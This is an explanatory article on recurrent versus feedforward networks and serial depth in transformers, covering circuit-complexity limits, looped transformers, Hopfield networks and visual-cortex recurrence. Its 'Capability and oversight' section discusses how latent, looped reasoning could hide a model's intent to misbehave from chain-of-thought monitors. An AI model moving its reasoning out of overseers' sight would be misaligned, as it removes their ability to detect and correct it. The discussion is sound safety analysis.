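# Feedforward, recurrent and reciprocally connected networks for deliberative reasoning in AI

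## What feeds back, and why deliberation needs steps

An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the result on. Training adjusts the weights until the network produces the right outputs. Networks differ in where a result can go next. In a feedforward network, information moves from input to output through a fixed number of layers and never returns. A recurrent network takes its own earlier state as input, so it can keep working on a problem with the same weights.

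Most large language models, the programs behind chatbots, use the transformer, a feedforward design. They still solve problems that take many steps, largely because they write out their reasoning and read it back as they go. Researchers have also built models that do more of this work in loops inside the network, where nobody can simply read it. These loops may make a model more capable for its size, but they may also deprive the people who oversee AI systems of written reasoning, one of their more useful tools.

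### Three kinds of wiring

*Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), calls a network recurrent if its connections contain a cycle of any length, so that some unit's value depends on its own earlier output. *Going in circles is the way forward*, a review of recurrence in vision (van Bergen and Kriegeskorte, 2020), describes two kinds of connection that can be added to a plain stack of processing areas. Lateral connections carry an area's output back into the same area, and feedback connections carry it to an earlier area. Without them, the number of transformations between input and output equals the number of areas, whatever the input.

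The behaviour of a recurrent network fits in one line:

h(t+1) = f(h(t), x)

Here x is the input, h(t) is the hidden state (the numbers that hold the network's intermediate results) after t updates, and f is the update, which uses the same weights at every step. Suppose the network is a single unit that halves its previous value and adds the input, so that h(t+1) = 0.5 × h(t) + x. If x is 1 and the unit starts at 0, the first three updates give 1, 1.5 and 1.75. Further updates bring the value closer to 2, where another update would change nothing.

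Reciprocal connections run both ways between units or areas, so each influences the other until their values settle or time runs out. Suppose unit A computes 1 plus half of B's value, and B computes half of A's value. If both start at 0 and update together, A and B hold 1 and 0, then 1 and 0.5, then 1.25 and 0.5, and they approach 4/3 and 2/3. A's output returns to A through B, so a reciprocally connected network is one kind of recurrent network. The brain has many reciprocal connections. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte report that the links between areas of the primate visual cortex are dense and mostly run in both directions.

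### Unrolling a loop

The single unit above can also be drawn as three units in a row. The first takes in 0 and x and produces 1, the second takes in that 1 and x and produces 1.5, and the third takes in 1.5 and x and produces 1.75. Every arrow now points forward, so the drawing shows a three-layer feedforward network whose layers all share the weight 0.5. Engineers call this unrolling and do it routinely. Jurafsky and Martin explain that software can unroll a recurrent network for a given input and then train the result like any other feedforward network.

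So any recurrent network that runs for a fixed number of steps can be unrolled into a feedforward network that computes the same thing. van Bergen and Kriegeskorte argue that recurrence still adds something, because a feedforward network is a recurrent one with the returning connections set to zero, and the unrolled network may be too big for any real brain or device. Updating the unit above a thousand times takes one unit, while the unrolled version needs a thousand. Not every deep feedforward network can be folded into a small recurrent one, because folding works only where the same operation is useful repeatedly.

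The first practical difference between the two designs is whether depth can grow with the problem. A feedforward network uses the same number of layers on an easy input as on a hard one. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte describe a recurrent image classifier, built by Spoerer and colleagues, that stopped as soon as its confidence passed a threshold, so it finished quickly on many images and ran longer on difficult ones. By moving the threshold, the researchers could roughly match the accuracy of three separate feedforward networks, using as much computation as each one did. The recurrent model was no more accurate for the same average computation, but the researchers could trade speed for accuracy without switching networks.

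Reusing weights has effects of its own, even when depth is equal. The survey *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Saunshi and colleagues compared a block of 12 layers run twice with 24 distinct layers, training each model on 250 billion tokens of text. The looped model did better on mathematical word problems, with an average score of 34.3 against 29.3. It did worse at predicting ordinary text, with a perplexity (a measure of surprise, where lower is better) of 7.90 against 7.40. That is not surprising, since it had about half as many layer weights to store what it learned. The result on word problems suggests that repetition can suit reasoning in particular, but a single comparison can't settle that.

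Networks also differ in where they store intermediate results. They can use a hidden state that each update overwrites, the successive layers of a stack, or text that accumulates. This difference may matter more than the other two to a person who wants to check the work.

### The transformer in outline

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (12 to 96 or more, according to Jurafsky and Martin). At each layer, attention mixes information from earlier positions into the vector at a given position, and a small feedforward network then transforms the result.

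Jurafsky and Martin illustrate attention with the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired". At the word "it", the layer computes a query vector and compares that vector with a key vector for each token so far. The better the match, the more that token's value vector contributes to the result, so "it" can take on information from "chicken". After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which completes one forward pass. The program then picks a token, adds it to the text and starts the next pass.

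No token can attend to later tokens, so the keys and values of earlier tokens never change, and the software stores them in the KV cache. The cache carries hidden information from one forward pass to the next, much like recurrence. But when a layer processes a new token, it reads from earlier tokens only what the layer below it produced. Information therefore moves forward through the text and up through the layers, never from a higher layer to a lower one.

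In *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) describe what happens when a model has to track a changing situation. Each update builds on the last one and appears at least one layer higher, "eventually topping out of the model". In their example, a man takes his fishing pole and drives to the bank. Gemini 2.5 Flash first gave advice about footwear for a river bank, then called it highly likely that the man would find an ATM there. Mozer and colleagues explain this with earlier work on a smaller model, in which "bank" was still ambiguous in the shallow layers and became a river bank only in deep layers, which the shallow layers at later tokens could not access. They acknowledge that newer models rarely make this mistake, so the example illustrates the mechanism but is little evidence of how often it causes problems.

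In a standard transformer, the only route from the top of the stack to the bottom is through a token the model writes, which enters the next forward pass at the first layer. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) stress this point in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*.

### Deliberation and serial depth

Deliberation here means computation in several dependent steps, where each step needs the result of an earlier one. The number of steps varies with the problem, and the system keeps and revises the intermediate results. Addressing a hundred envelopes is parallel work, so ten people can finish in about a tenth of the time one person would need. A treasure hunt in which each clue gives the location of the next is serial work, and extra helpers don't speed it up because nobody can look for the fifth clue until someone has read the fourth.

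Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, make the same distinction with Sudoku. Many blanks in an easy puzzle can be filled independently, while each blank in a hard puzzle depends on others. Several easy puzzles may require as much total computation as one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the easy ones. Liu and colleagues complain that AI researchers usually report computation as a single total, which hides this difference.

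Serial depth is the number of operations that must happen one after another, however much happens in parallel. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define this precisely by representing a computation as a circuit of simple operations that each combine at most two numbers. The depth of a circuit is its longest path from input to output. The depth of a task is the depth of the shallowest circuit of manageable size that performs it. They limit the size because a huge lookup table could otherwise replace almost any calculation.

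The word "shallowest" matters because a task can look serial without being so. Adding eight numbers one at a time takes seven steps in a row, but adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, takes three. Mozer and colleagues give the similar example of checking whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. The obvious method updates a tally at every digit. A transformer can instead combine neighbouring digits in its first layer, pairs of pairs in its second, and so on, so it needs only ten layers for 1,024 digits. Mozer and colleagues count such shortcuts among the reasons transformers do so well without recurrence.

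Most complexity theorists believe, without a proof, that some problems with efficient step-by-step solutions have no efficient parallel ones. Liu and colleagues therefore propose that reasoning, decision-making and the simulation of physical systems need more serial computation, and that adding parallel computation will not be enough. They note that their claim concerns the worst cases of a problem, that the cases found in practice may be easier, and that an approximate answer found in parallel may be good enough. These are large concessions. The theory limits what a fixed stack of layers can do, but only experiments can show how often useful tasks reach that limit.

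### Four places for a loop

If deliberation takes more dependent steps than a single forward pass provides, the system has to feed some result back in for further computation. This loop can run in four places.

| Where the loop runs | What comes back | What sets the number of steps | Can a person read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between units, until they settle | The current values of connected units | How soon the values stop changing, or a time limit | Not directly |
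| Along the sequence of tokens | A hidden state left over from the previous token | The length of the text | Not directly |
| Through written output | The tokens the model has just written | How much the model writes | Yes, as text |
| Through the layers of one forward pass | The output of a block of layers | The number of repetitions | Not directly |

Units A and B above formed a settling loop. A loop along the tokens applies the update rule once per token, with a new x each time, so a longer text gets more steps even if it is no harder. In a loop through written output, the network itself stays feedforward, and the text it writes returns to it as input.

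Le and colleagues describe the loop through the layers in three parts. An opening part turns the input into a first hidden state, a core of L layers updates that state R times with the same weights, and a closing part turns the final state into a prediction. They call the product R × L the effective recurrent depth. A core of four layers that runs eight times has an effective depth of 32 but only four layers' worth of weights. One turn of the loop need not match one step of the task. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) counts the two separately because a single turn updates every position in the text at once.

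Sources appear to disagree about how much this loop achieves. Liu and colleagues list repeated layers among the methods that can solve inherently serial problems. Mozer and colleagues hold that a looped transformer still cannot track a changing situation indefinitely, because all positions move up the taller stack together and the representation of the current situation still moves towards the top layer. The two claims are compatible if the outcome depends on the number of repetitions. A fixed number raises the network's limit but does not remove it. If the number grows with the input, as in one of the designs that *Beyond the Training Horizon* examines, the limit grows too, but each extra repetition requires running the whole core again.

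Some designs use two of the four places at once. *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) describes a model that still writes tokens but also blends the hidden state from its top layer into the input for the next token. The state therefore travels both along the text and from the top of the stack to the bottom. This adds less than 1% to the computation during writing, but training is more awkward because it takes several sequential passes. Another design, continuous thought, feeds a vector back to the first layer in place of a written token.

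### Capability and oversight

What a loop adds to capability depends heavily on what researchers hold equal when comparing models. A looped model may beat a plain one with the same number of weights but lose to a plain one of the same depth, and Le and colleagues warn that findings from one of these comparisons may not carry over to the other.

The loop also affects how well people can read, limit and steer the computation. Limiting it is often easy, since an operator can cap the number of repetitions about as readily as the number of written tokens. Reading and steering it are harder without text. Researchers use the term latent reasoning for multi-step reasoning that runs in what *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calls "opaque continuous vectors". *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) treats a move to such reasoning as one way overseers could lose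 the chance to spot an intent to misbehave in what a model writes.

Researchers at Google DeepMind have drawn opposite conclusions about whether to use recurrence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers "may want to avoid recurrent architectures" so that the written reasoning stays informative. Mozer and colleagues want models to shift routine thinking out of text and into recurrent hidden states. They argue that people settle the meaning of an ambiguous word without talking to themselves about it, and that a model required to write down every such inference wastes computation and fills up its context.

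Their disagreement is partly about which thoughts matter. An overseer needs a record of a model's plans far more than a record of which sense of "bank" it chose. But a loop that can carry word senses can perhaps carry plans too, and nothing in the architecture separates the two. Writing the reasoning out as text doesn't guarantee that an overseer can follow it either. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, a proposal from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, want developers to report how much serial computation their models can do between readable steps. They acknowledge that ordinary further training could make the written steps illegible without changing that figure.

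## Tracking swapped cups: what a fixed-depth transformer cannot do

Suppose five cups stand in a row and someone makes n swaps, each exchanging the cups at two positions. The task is to work out where each cup ends up. A child can do this by following the swaps one at a time and remembering only the current order of the row. But most theorists expect that no transformer with a fixed number of layers can do it in a single forward pass for every n.

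Tracking the swapped cups is a simple example of state tracking, which means following a situation as it changes. Other examples are following a chess game from its list of moves and following the values of variables in a program. The cup problem is useful because its rules fit in a sentence and theorists know exactly how hard it is, assuming one unproved conjecture.

### Eight swaps in eight steps, or in three

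Label the cups A to E and start them in alphabetical order. Here are eight swaps and the row that each one leaves behind.

| Swap | Positions swapped | Row afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| 3 | 3 and 4 | B C D A E |
| 4 | 4 and 5 | B C D E A |
| 5 | 1 and 3 | D C B E A |
| 6 | 2 and 5 | D A B E C |
| 7 | 3 and 4 | D A E B C |
| 8 | 1 and 5 | C A E B D |

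Each row depends on the row above it, so this method takes eight dependent steps.

A faster method combines the swaps first and applies the result to the cups at the end. A list of five numbers describes any shuffle, giving for each position the place its new cup came from. Swaps 1 and 2 together turn A B C D E into B C A D E, so their list is 2 3 1 4 5. You can write that list without knowing where the cups stood beforehand, so four people could combine the four neighbouring pairs of swaps at the same time.

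| Step | Swaps covered | Resulting lists |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 | 23145, 12453, 35142, 52431 |
| 2 | 1–4, 5–8 | 23451, 25413 |
| 3 | 1–8 | 31524 |

We combine two lists by replacing each number in the second with the entry at that position in the first. In the last step, the second list starts with 2, and the second entry of the first list is 3, so the combined list starts with 3. The final list, 31524, puts the third cup first, the first cup second and so on, which gives C A E B D, as before.

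So 1,024 swaps take ten steps, as 1,024 digits did in the test for an odd number of 1s. But the number of steps still grows with n, while a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

### Circuits of constant depth

Theorists study this limit by comparing transformers with circuits. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys this approach. Each gate in a circuit takes in 0s and 1s and outputs a 0 or a 1. A circuit handles inputs of only one length, so theorists consider a family with one circuit for each input length n, and ask how the number of gates (the size) and the depth grow with n. A simple program must be able to generate every circuit in the family from n, which prevents anyone from building the answers into the wiring.

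A threshold circuit is made of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1, and every gate except NOT can take any number of inputs. TC0 is the class of problems that families of these circuits can solve with constant depth and polynomial size. Constant depth means that the longest path from input to output doesn't grow with the length of the input. Polynomial size means that the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³.

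Majority gates make counting easy. If some of its inputs are fixed at 0 or 1, a majority gate can test whether at least k of the others are 1. Testing for an odd number of 1s therefore no longer needs a tree. One level has a gate for each k, which tests whether at least k digits are 1. The next levels find the k for which "at least k" is true and "at least k + 1" is false, and a last gate outputs whether that k is odd. The circuit needs only a handful of levels, however long the string is.

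Counting works there because the order of the digits doesn't matter, but the order of the swaps affects where the cups end up. Swapping positions 1 and 2 and then positions 2 and 3 gives B C A D E, while the same two swaps in the opposite order give C A B D E. A circuit that only counted how often each swap occurred would give the same answer for both.

### Why a transformer fits inside TC0

The comparison starts with precision, the number of bits the network uses for each number. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe log n bits, up to a constant factor, as a common choice for an input of length n. Ten bits are enough to number 1,024 positions, and each doubling of the input requires one more bit. With a constant number of bits, a position could not spread its attention evenly over a long input, because each token's share would eventually be too small to represent. Unlimited precision would give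 the network powers that no real computer has.

The next step is to replace each part of a layer with a small circuit. Comparing a query with a key means multiplying and adding numbers of about log n bits. Attention then averages the value vectors of up to n positions, which requires majority gates because it means adding n numbers in constant depth. The layer's feedforward network does a fixed amount of arithmetic at each position. The circuits for all positions run in parallel, so covering the whole input takes more copies of them but no more depth.

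If one layer takes c levels of gates, a transformer with L layers takes c × L levels. Neither c nor L depends on n, so the whole forward pass is a threshold circuit of constant depth and polynomial size. The proof of this result does not rely on any conjecture. Kolaitis and Sengupta credit the result to several groups and add that the bound is nearly tight, because transformers of this kind can solve every problem in TC0 if their vectors may grow polynomially with n.

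### Why five cups are the hard case

The tree of combined swaps belongs to a second class, NC1. In *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers*, Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026) define this class by circuits whose depth grows as log n and whose gates take a bounded number of inputs, such as two. Five cups have only 120 possible orders, so a small fixed-size circuit can combine any two lists, and the tree needs about log n levels of these circuits. Everything in TC0 is also in NC1, but no one knows whether NC1 contains anything more.

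In the 1980s David Barrington proved that the cup problem is complete for NC1, which means every problem in the class can be rewritten as a cup problem of polynomial length. His proof builds logic gates out of shuffles. In one version, shuffle P rotates the cups at positions 1, 2 and 3, and Q rotates those at positions 3, 4 and 5. If we perform P, perform Q, undo P and then undo Q, the row A B C D E becomes B C A D E, then B C D E A, then D B C E A, and finally D B A C E, so three cups have moved.

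One input bit, x, can control whether P and its undoing are performed, and another bit, y, can do the same for Q. If x is 0, only Q and its undoing can remain, and they cancel. The same is true of P and its undoing if y is 0. The cups therefore move only when x and y are both 1, which makes the four shuffles an AND gate. Adding a final shuffle that reverses the movement the list would produce makes a NOT gate, because the cups then move only if the original list would have left them in place. AND and NOT gates are enough to build any logic circuit.

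The AND gate's output is a rotation of three cups, so it can take the place of P or Q in a larger gate. Each level of the original circuit makes the list of shuffles about four times as long, so a circuit with log₂ n levels becomes a list of about n² shuffles, which is still polynomial. To get back to plain swaps, we can write each rotation as two swaps and each omitted rotation as one swap performed twice.

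The construction needs at least five cups to work at every nesting depth. With four or fewer, nesting these gates soon produces a list that moves nothing, and constant-depth threshold circuits can solve those smaller puzzles.

So if a constant-depth threshold circuit could solve the cup problem at every length, a similar circuit could solve every problem in NC1, and TC0 and NC1 would be the same class. If they differ, no transformer with a fixed number of layers and log n bits of precision can track five cups through arbitrarily many swaps in one pass. The same limit applies to evaluating a logical formula whose variables have been assigned values, which is also an NC1-complete problem. A transformer can avoid the limit by writing down the order of the cups after every swap, because it then runs a forward pass for each swap.

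### How much extra depth is enough

The extra depth needed is small. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that transformers can recognise every regular language if their depth grows as log n, where n is the length of the input. A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise by reading one symbol at a time. The cup problem fits this description, with the 120 possible orders of the cups as the states.

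For n symbols, their network runs a block of eight layers ⌈log₂ n⌉ times (the brackets mean rounding up), then nine more layers. Eight symbols take 33 layers and 1,024 symbols take 89, but the network stores weights for only 17. If every layer can have its own weights, 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough, or 17 layers for eight symbols and 45 for 1,024.

Much of the difficulty is in a step not shown in the table of lists above. At each level of the tree, every position has to use remainders to work out whether to combine with another position. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore began by showing how seven layers can divide small whole numbers. Bingbin Liu and colleagues had published a log-depth construction in 2023, but it needed different weights for each input length and an unusual kind of transformer.

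A similar method solves graph connectivity. A graph is a set of points with links between some of them, and the task is to decide whether any path leads from one given point to another. Merrill and Sabharwal regard this as the core of multi-step reasoning, where a conclusion may lie many links away from the premises. Their network first records which pairs of points have a direct link. It then finds pairs connected through a midpoint, which gives all paths of up to two links, and joins those paths to get paths of up to four links, then eight, and so on. For n points, the computation takes 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers.

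The network also needs n³ blank tokens as working space, one for every combination of start, midpoint and end. For 128 points, that is over two million tokens. The shallow solution does its work in parallel, but a person solving the same maze with a pencil would do far less work in total.

Merrill and Sabharwal show that a fixed-depth transformer stays inside TC0 even if its vectors, or its supply of blank tokens, grow polynomially with n. So if TC0 and NC1 differ, extra width can make up for the missing layers in the cup problem at every length only if it grows faster than any polynomial in n. Running many copies doesn't help either. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) proved a similar limit for polynomially many short chains of thought followed by a majority vote. If each chain has a constant length, the whole procedure is still a TC0 circuit. Under a separate conjecture,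 its accuracy on a connectivity task with two possible answers falls towards chance as the graphs grow.

These theorems imply that each extra pass through the loop doubles the sequence length a looped transformer can handle. Ten passes are enough to follow a thousand swaps, and the model writes out no intermediate steps for an overseer to read.

### What trained networks manage

Even when suitable weights are proven to exist, training may not find them. Merrill and Sabharwal tested whether it does on a problem similar to the cup problem. Each input was a sequence of shuffles of five objects, drawn from the 60 shuffles that an even number of swaps can produce. At every position, the network had to give the combined effect of all the shuffles so far. They trained ordinary transformers, without loops, on 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 shuffles. For each network, they recorded the furthest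 position at which accuracy was still at least 95%, and kept the best result from several training runs.

In one series the width stayed at 512 and the depth d ranged from 6 to 24 layers. The solvable length n closely followed the line d = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8. This formula gives about 23 shuffles for a network with 6 layers and about 310 for one with 24. Each doubling of the length requires roughly five more layers.

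In the other series, the depth stayed at 6 layers and the width w ran from 128 to 1,024. The fit was n = 7.2 log₂ w − 41.7, so each doubling of the width added only about seven shuffles. By this fit, a 6-layer network would need a width of about 2⁴⁹ to match the 24-layer one. Merrill and Sabharwal tried only four widths, so this figure shouldn't be taken literally, but adding width clearly helped much less than adding depth.

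Training needed 4.8 more layers for each doubling of sequence length, close to the 4 in their construction with separate weights. The absolute lengths agree less well. With 24 layers, that construction is guaranteed to work for only 16 symbols, while the trained network handled about 310, though the guarantee is for perfect answers and the experiment accepted 95%. The theory seems to predict how the required depth grows with length, but it is a poor guide to the length a particular network can handle.

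All of these tests used sequence lengths that appeared in training. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2023), by Bingbin Liu and colleagues, also tested longer sequences. They trained transformers to imitate many small machines with a fixed number of states, and called a solution a shortcut if it used far fewer layers than the machine took steps. Ordinary training often produced shortcuts that worked well on sequences like those in training, but accuracy dropped when the sequences got longer or the mix of symbols changed.

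A shortcut in this sense can be a valid method, like the tree for the cups or counting the 1s in a string. But a network with a fixed number of layers can pass every test at the lengths it was trained on without having learned a rule that works at every length. If TC0 and NC1 differ, training cannot give it such a rule for the cups.

### Finite inputs

The theorem is asymptotic. It describes what happens as n grows without limit, so it doesn't rule out any particular length. By the log-depth result's formula for separate weights, a transformer with 32 layers can handle any regular language up to length 64, and one with 80 layers up to length 262,144. (Merrill and Sabharwal's introduction gives 107 and 440,000, which leaves out the rounding up in their formula.) The length of 262,144 matches the 256k-token context window that Kolaitis and Sengupta give as an example for real models, so a deep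 enough transformer could in principle track cups through everything it can read.

A language model may not do so. Merrill and Sabharwal's networks were trained on 100 million examples of a single task and could use all their layers for it. A language model trained on ordinary text has to use the same layers for grammar, facts and everything else, and it may rarely see a problem where building the tree helps. In practice, training probably limits a language model well before TC0 does.

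It is also easy to apply the theorem to systems it doesn't cover. Yuan and colleagues open their survey of these barriers with low scores on hard mathematics, such as Gemini 3 Pro's 23.44% on the MathArena Apex competition problems. But the limit on fixed depth applies to a single forward pass, and models that attempt such problems usually write out long reasoning first. Low scores at one moment are also weak evidence of a permanent barrier. Within the same year, an AI from OpenAI had settled a famous open question in complexity theory.

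### Which claims rest on which conjecture

That question was the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis was that 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be made true, takes exponential time in the number of variables. OpenAI published a faster algorithm in October 2026. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the algorithm also refuted the strong form of the hypothesis. Results that assumed either form are no longer supported, although they may still be true.

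None of the limits on transformers described here assume the hypothesis, which concerns the time needed to solve a hard search problem. But the cup problem takes little time, only one quick update per swap. The open question is how far parallel work can shorten the longest chain of dependent steps, and that depends on other conjectures.

| Claim | Unproved assumption |
|---|---|
| A transformer with fixed depth and log n bits of precision solves only problems in TC0 | None |
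| Such a transformer cannot track five cups at every length, even with polynomially growing width | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Such a transformer cannot solve graph connectivity at every size | TC0 does not contain L |
| Depth that grows as log n is enough for regular languages and graph connectivity | None |
| Depth that grows as log n is not enough to evaluate every logic circuit | NC ≠ P |

L is the class of problems that a computer can solve with about log n bits of working memory. Mirtaheri and colleagues assume that TC0 does not contain L. This is a safer assumption than TC0 ≠ NC1. Because L contains all of NC1, it follows from TC0 ≠ NC1, and it could hold even if TC0 and NC1 were equal. The last assumption in the table, NC ≠ P, is the formal version of the belief behind *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that not every efficient computation can be made parallel. If it is right, even a loop whose number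 of turns grows as log n will be unable to do some tasks.

A proof that TC0 and NC1 differ did not seem close in 2026. Kolaitis and Sengupta wrote in August that nobody knew whether TC0 was equal even to PTIME, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. PTIME contains NC1, so a proof that TC0 ≠ NC1 would have settled that question too. In November Anthropic published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a major conjecture about circuits that add and multiply. But Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), explains that the proof provides no technique for separating the traditional classes, which concern circuits working on 0s and 1s.

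In *Theoretical Limitations of Multi-Layer Transformer* (2024), Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu proved a limit that doesn't depend on any unproven conjecture. Their task is to work through a series of lookup tables, where the result from one table is the entry to look up in the next. A transformer with L layers can work through L tables only if its width grows at least as fast as some fixed power of the input length. With one more layer, an exponentially smaller width is enough.

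This bound is certain but weaker than the conditional one. A width that grows as a power of n is still polynomial, so the result doesn't put the task outside TC0, and it doesn't cover the case of five cups. It also applies only to decoders, the usual design for language models, in which no token can attend to later ones. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that a comparable bound for encoders, in which every token can attend to every other, would imply new lower bounds for constant-depth circuits, which would be a breakthrough.

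## Networks that settle: Hopfield memories, visual cortex and equilibrium models

A reciprocally connected network has no fixed depth, since it can keep updating its units until their values settle. The values might instead keep changing forever, but the physicist John Hopfield worked out a condition under which they always settle.

### The Hopfield network

*Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) described a network that stores patterns and recovers them from damaged copies. Hopfield shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for this work. *They used physics to find patterns in information* (Davour, 2024), the Nobel organisation's account for general readers, compares recall to a ball rolling through a landscape of hills and valleys until it stops at the bottom of a nearby valley.

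In the version that is easiest to work by hand, every unit has the value +1 or −1. Units i and j share a weight wᵢⱼ, which is the same in both directions. To update unit i, we multiply every other unit's value by the weight it shares with unit i and add up the products:

hᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ sⱼ

Here sⱼ is the value of unit j. Unit i becomes +1 if the total is positive, becomes −1 if it is negative, and stays the same if it is zero. The units update one at a time, in random order.

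To store a pattern, we set the weight between each pair of units to the product of their values in that pattern, which is +1 if the values match and −1 if they differ. To store several patterns, we add up the products from all of them.

In a four-unit network that stores the pattern + − + −, units 1 and 3 match, and so do units 2 and 4, so the weights within those two pairs are +1. The other four weights are −1. Flipping unit 4 damages the pattern, giving + − + +, and the network then updates its units in order.

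| Unit updated | Total input | State afterwards | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | + − + + | 0 |
| 1 | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | + − + + | 0 |
| 2 | −1 − 1 + 1 = −1 | + − + + | 0 |
| 3 | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | + − + + | 0 |
| 4 | −1 − 1 − 1 = −3 | + − + − | −6 |

The three correct units each get two right signals and one wrong one, so they keep their values. Unit 4 gets three right signals and flips back, after which further updates change nothing.

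The last column is the height of the ball in the landscape. Hopfield defined the energy as

E = −½ Σ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different units, and the ½ corrects for counting each pair twice. A pair lowers the energy by 1 if its values fit the weight between them and raises it by 1 if they don't. In the damaged pattern, the three pairs that include unit 4 don't fit and the other three do, so the energy is 0. In the repaired pattern all six fit.

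An update can never raise this energy. The terms that involve unit i add up to −sᵢhᵢ, and hᵢ doesn't depend on unit i's own value. If the unit flips, its new value has the same sign as hᵢ, so their sum goes from +|hᵢ| to −|hᵢ| and the energy falls by 2|hᵢ|. For unit 4 the drop is 2 × 3 = 6, as in the table. Every flip lowers the energy, and four units have only 16 possible states, so the flipping has to stop.

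The proof requires the weights to be equal in both directions. If unit 1 copies unit 2, while unit 2 takes the opposite of unit 1's value, the pair never settles, because in every state one of them is due to flip. Hopfield found in simulations that larger networks with unequal random weights usually settled anyway, though some fell into a short cycle or wandered among a few similar states.

A network can settle on the wrong answer. The mirror image of the stored pattern, − + − +, also has an energy of −6. If we damage both units 3 and 4, the network recovers the original when unit 3 updates first, but ends in the mirror image when unit 1 does. Storing more patterns creates more unintended valleys. Hopfield stored five patterns in a 30-unit network and started it from random states. About 85% of the runs ended in a stored pattern or its mirror image, 10% in a stable state with no obvious meaning,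 and 5% close to a stored pattern.

Capacity is also small, since a network of N units holds only about 0.15N random patterns before recall becomes very unreliable. Hopfield's network of 100 units recalled five stored patterns almost perfectly, but when it stored 15, it recalled only about half of them with fewer than five wrong units.

### Boltzmann machines

A memory should fall into the nearest valley. A network that searches for the best solution to a problem should find the deepest one, and a rule that only goes downhill gets stuck. Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski (1985), in *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines*, solved this by adding noise. Each unit stands for a hypothesis that is on or off, and each weight is what they call a weak constraint, which a solution may violate at a cost. A unit turns on with probability

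p = 1 / (1 + e^(−ΔE/T))

where ΔE is how much lower the network's energy is with the unit on, and T is a setting that acts like temperature. If turning on would lower the energy by 2, the unit does so 62% of the time at T = 4 and 99.97% of the time at T = 0.25. The network starts hot, so it can climb out of shallow valleys, and then cools slowly.

A Boltzmann machine learns its weights from examples. The learning procedure measures how often two units are on together, first while the input units hold training examples and then while the network runs freely. It changes the weight between them in proportion to the difference. This also works for hidden units, whose correct values nobody specifies, but Ackley and colleagues admitted that it was very slow.

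### Late answers in the visual cortex

The visual cortex has many feedback connections, but anatomy alone doesn't show what they do. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte describe one view in which the core of object recognition is feedforward and feedback only adjusts it, for example by directing attention. Primates can recognise an object within about 200 milliseconds, which seems to support that view because it leaves little time for signals to go back and forth.

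In 2019, neuroscientists looked for images that do need the extra time. They showed 1,320 pictures of ten kinds of object to two macaque monkeys and 88 people, and gave the same pictures to AlexNet, a feedforward network with eight layers. The monkeys saw each picture for a tenth of a second and then chose between two objects. They did far better than AlexNet on 266 "challenge" images and about as well as AlexNet on 149 "control" images.

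The researchers then recorded activity at 424 sites in the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, the last main stage of the visual pathway. For every 10-millisecond window, they trained simple classifiers to identify the object from this activity, and noted when the classifiers first matched the monkeys' accuracy. This happened at a median of 115 milliseconds after a control image appeared and 145 milliseconds after a challenge image appeared. The neurons started responding equally early to both, so the delay came from processing after the first signals arrived.

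AlexNet's internal values also predicted the early responses better than the late ones. They explained about 44% of the explainable variation between 90 and 110 milliseconds, but less than 20% around the time when many challenge images were solved. Another test followed each image with a scrambled picture, which neuroscientists think mainly disrupts recurrent signals. When images were shown for 167 milliseconds or less, the scrambled picture hurt performance more on the challenge images than on the others, but this difference disappeared at 267 milliseconds.

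Recurrence is the simplest explanation for all this, but the experiment didn't switch off any feedback connections. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* combined brain-wave recordings with brain scans in people and found effects of recurrence first in early visual cortex and later in an area that responds to objects.

The choice of AlexNet matters too. Feedforward networks with more than 20 layers failed on fewer of the images and predicted the late responses better, by about six percentage points. So did CORnet, a recurrent network with only four layers. Extra layers and extra passes therefore had much the same effect on how well the networks predicted these neurons. The images that the deeper networks still failed on took the monkeys' brains even longer.

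### Tracing a path

In *Learning long-range spatial dependencies with horizontal gated recurrent units*, Linsley, Kim and colleagues (2018) compared the two designs on Pathfinder, a task where it is clearer why repetition should help. Each image shows two circles and two long, curved, dashed paths among shorter distracting ones. The network has to decide whether the circles mark the ends of the same path. The long paths had 6, 9 or 14 dashes, with a million images for each length.

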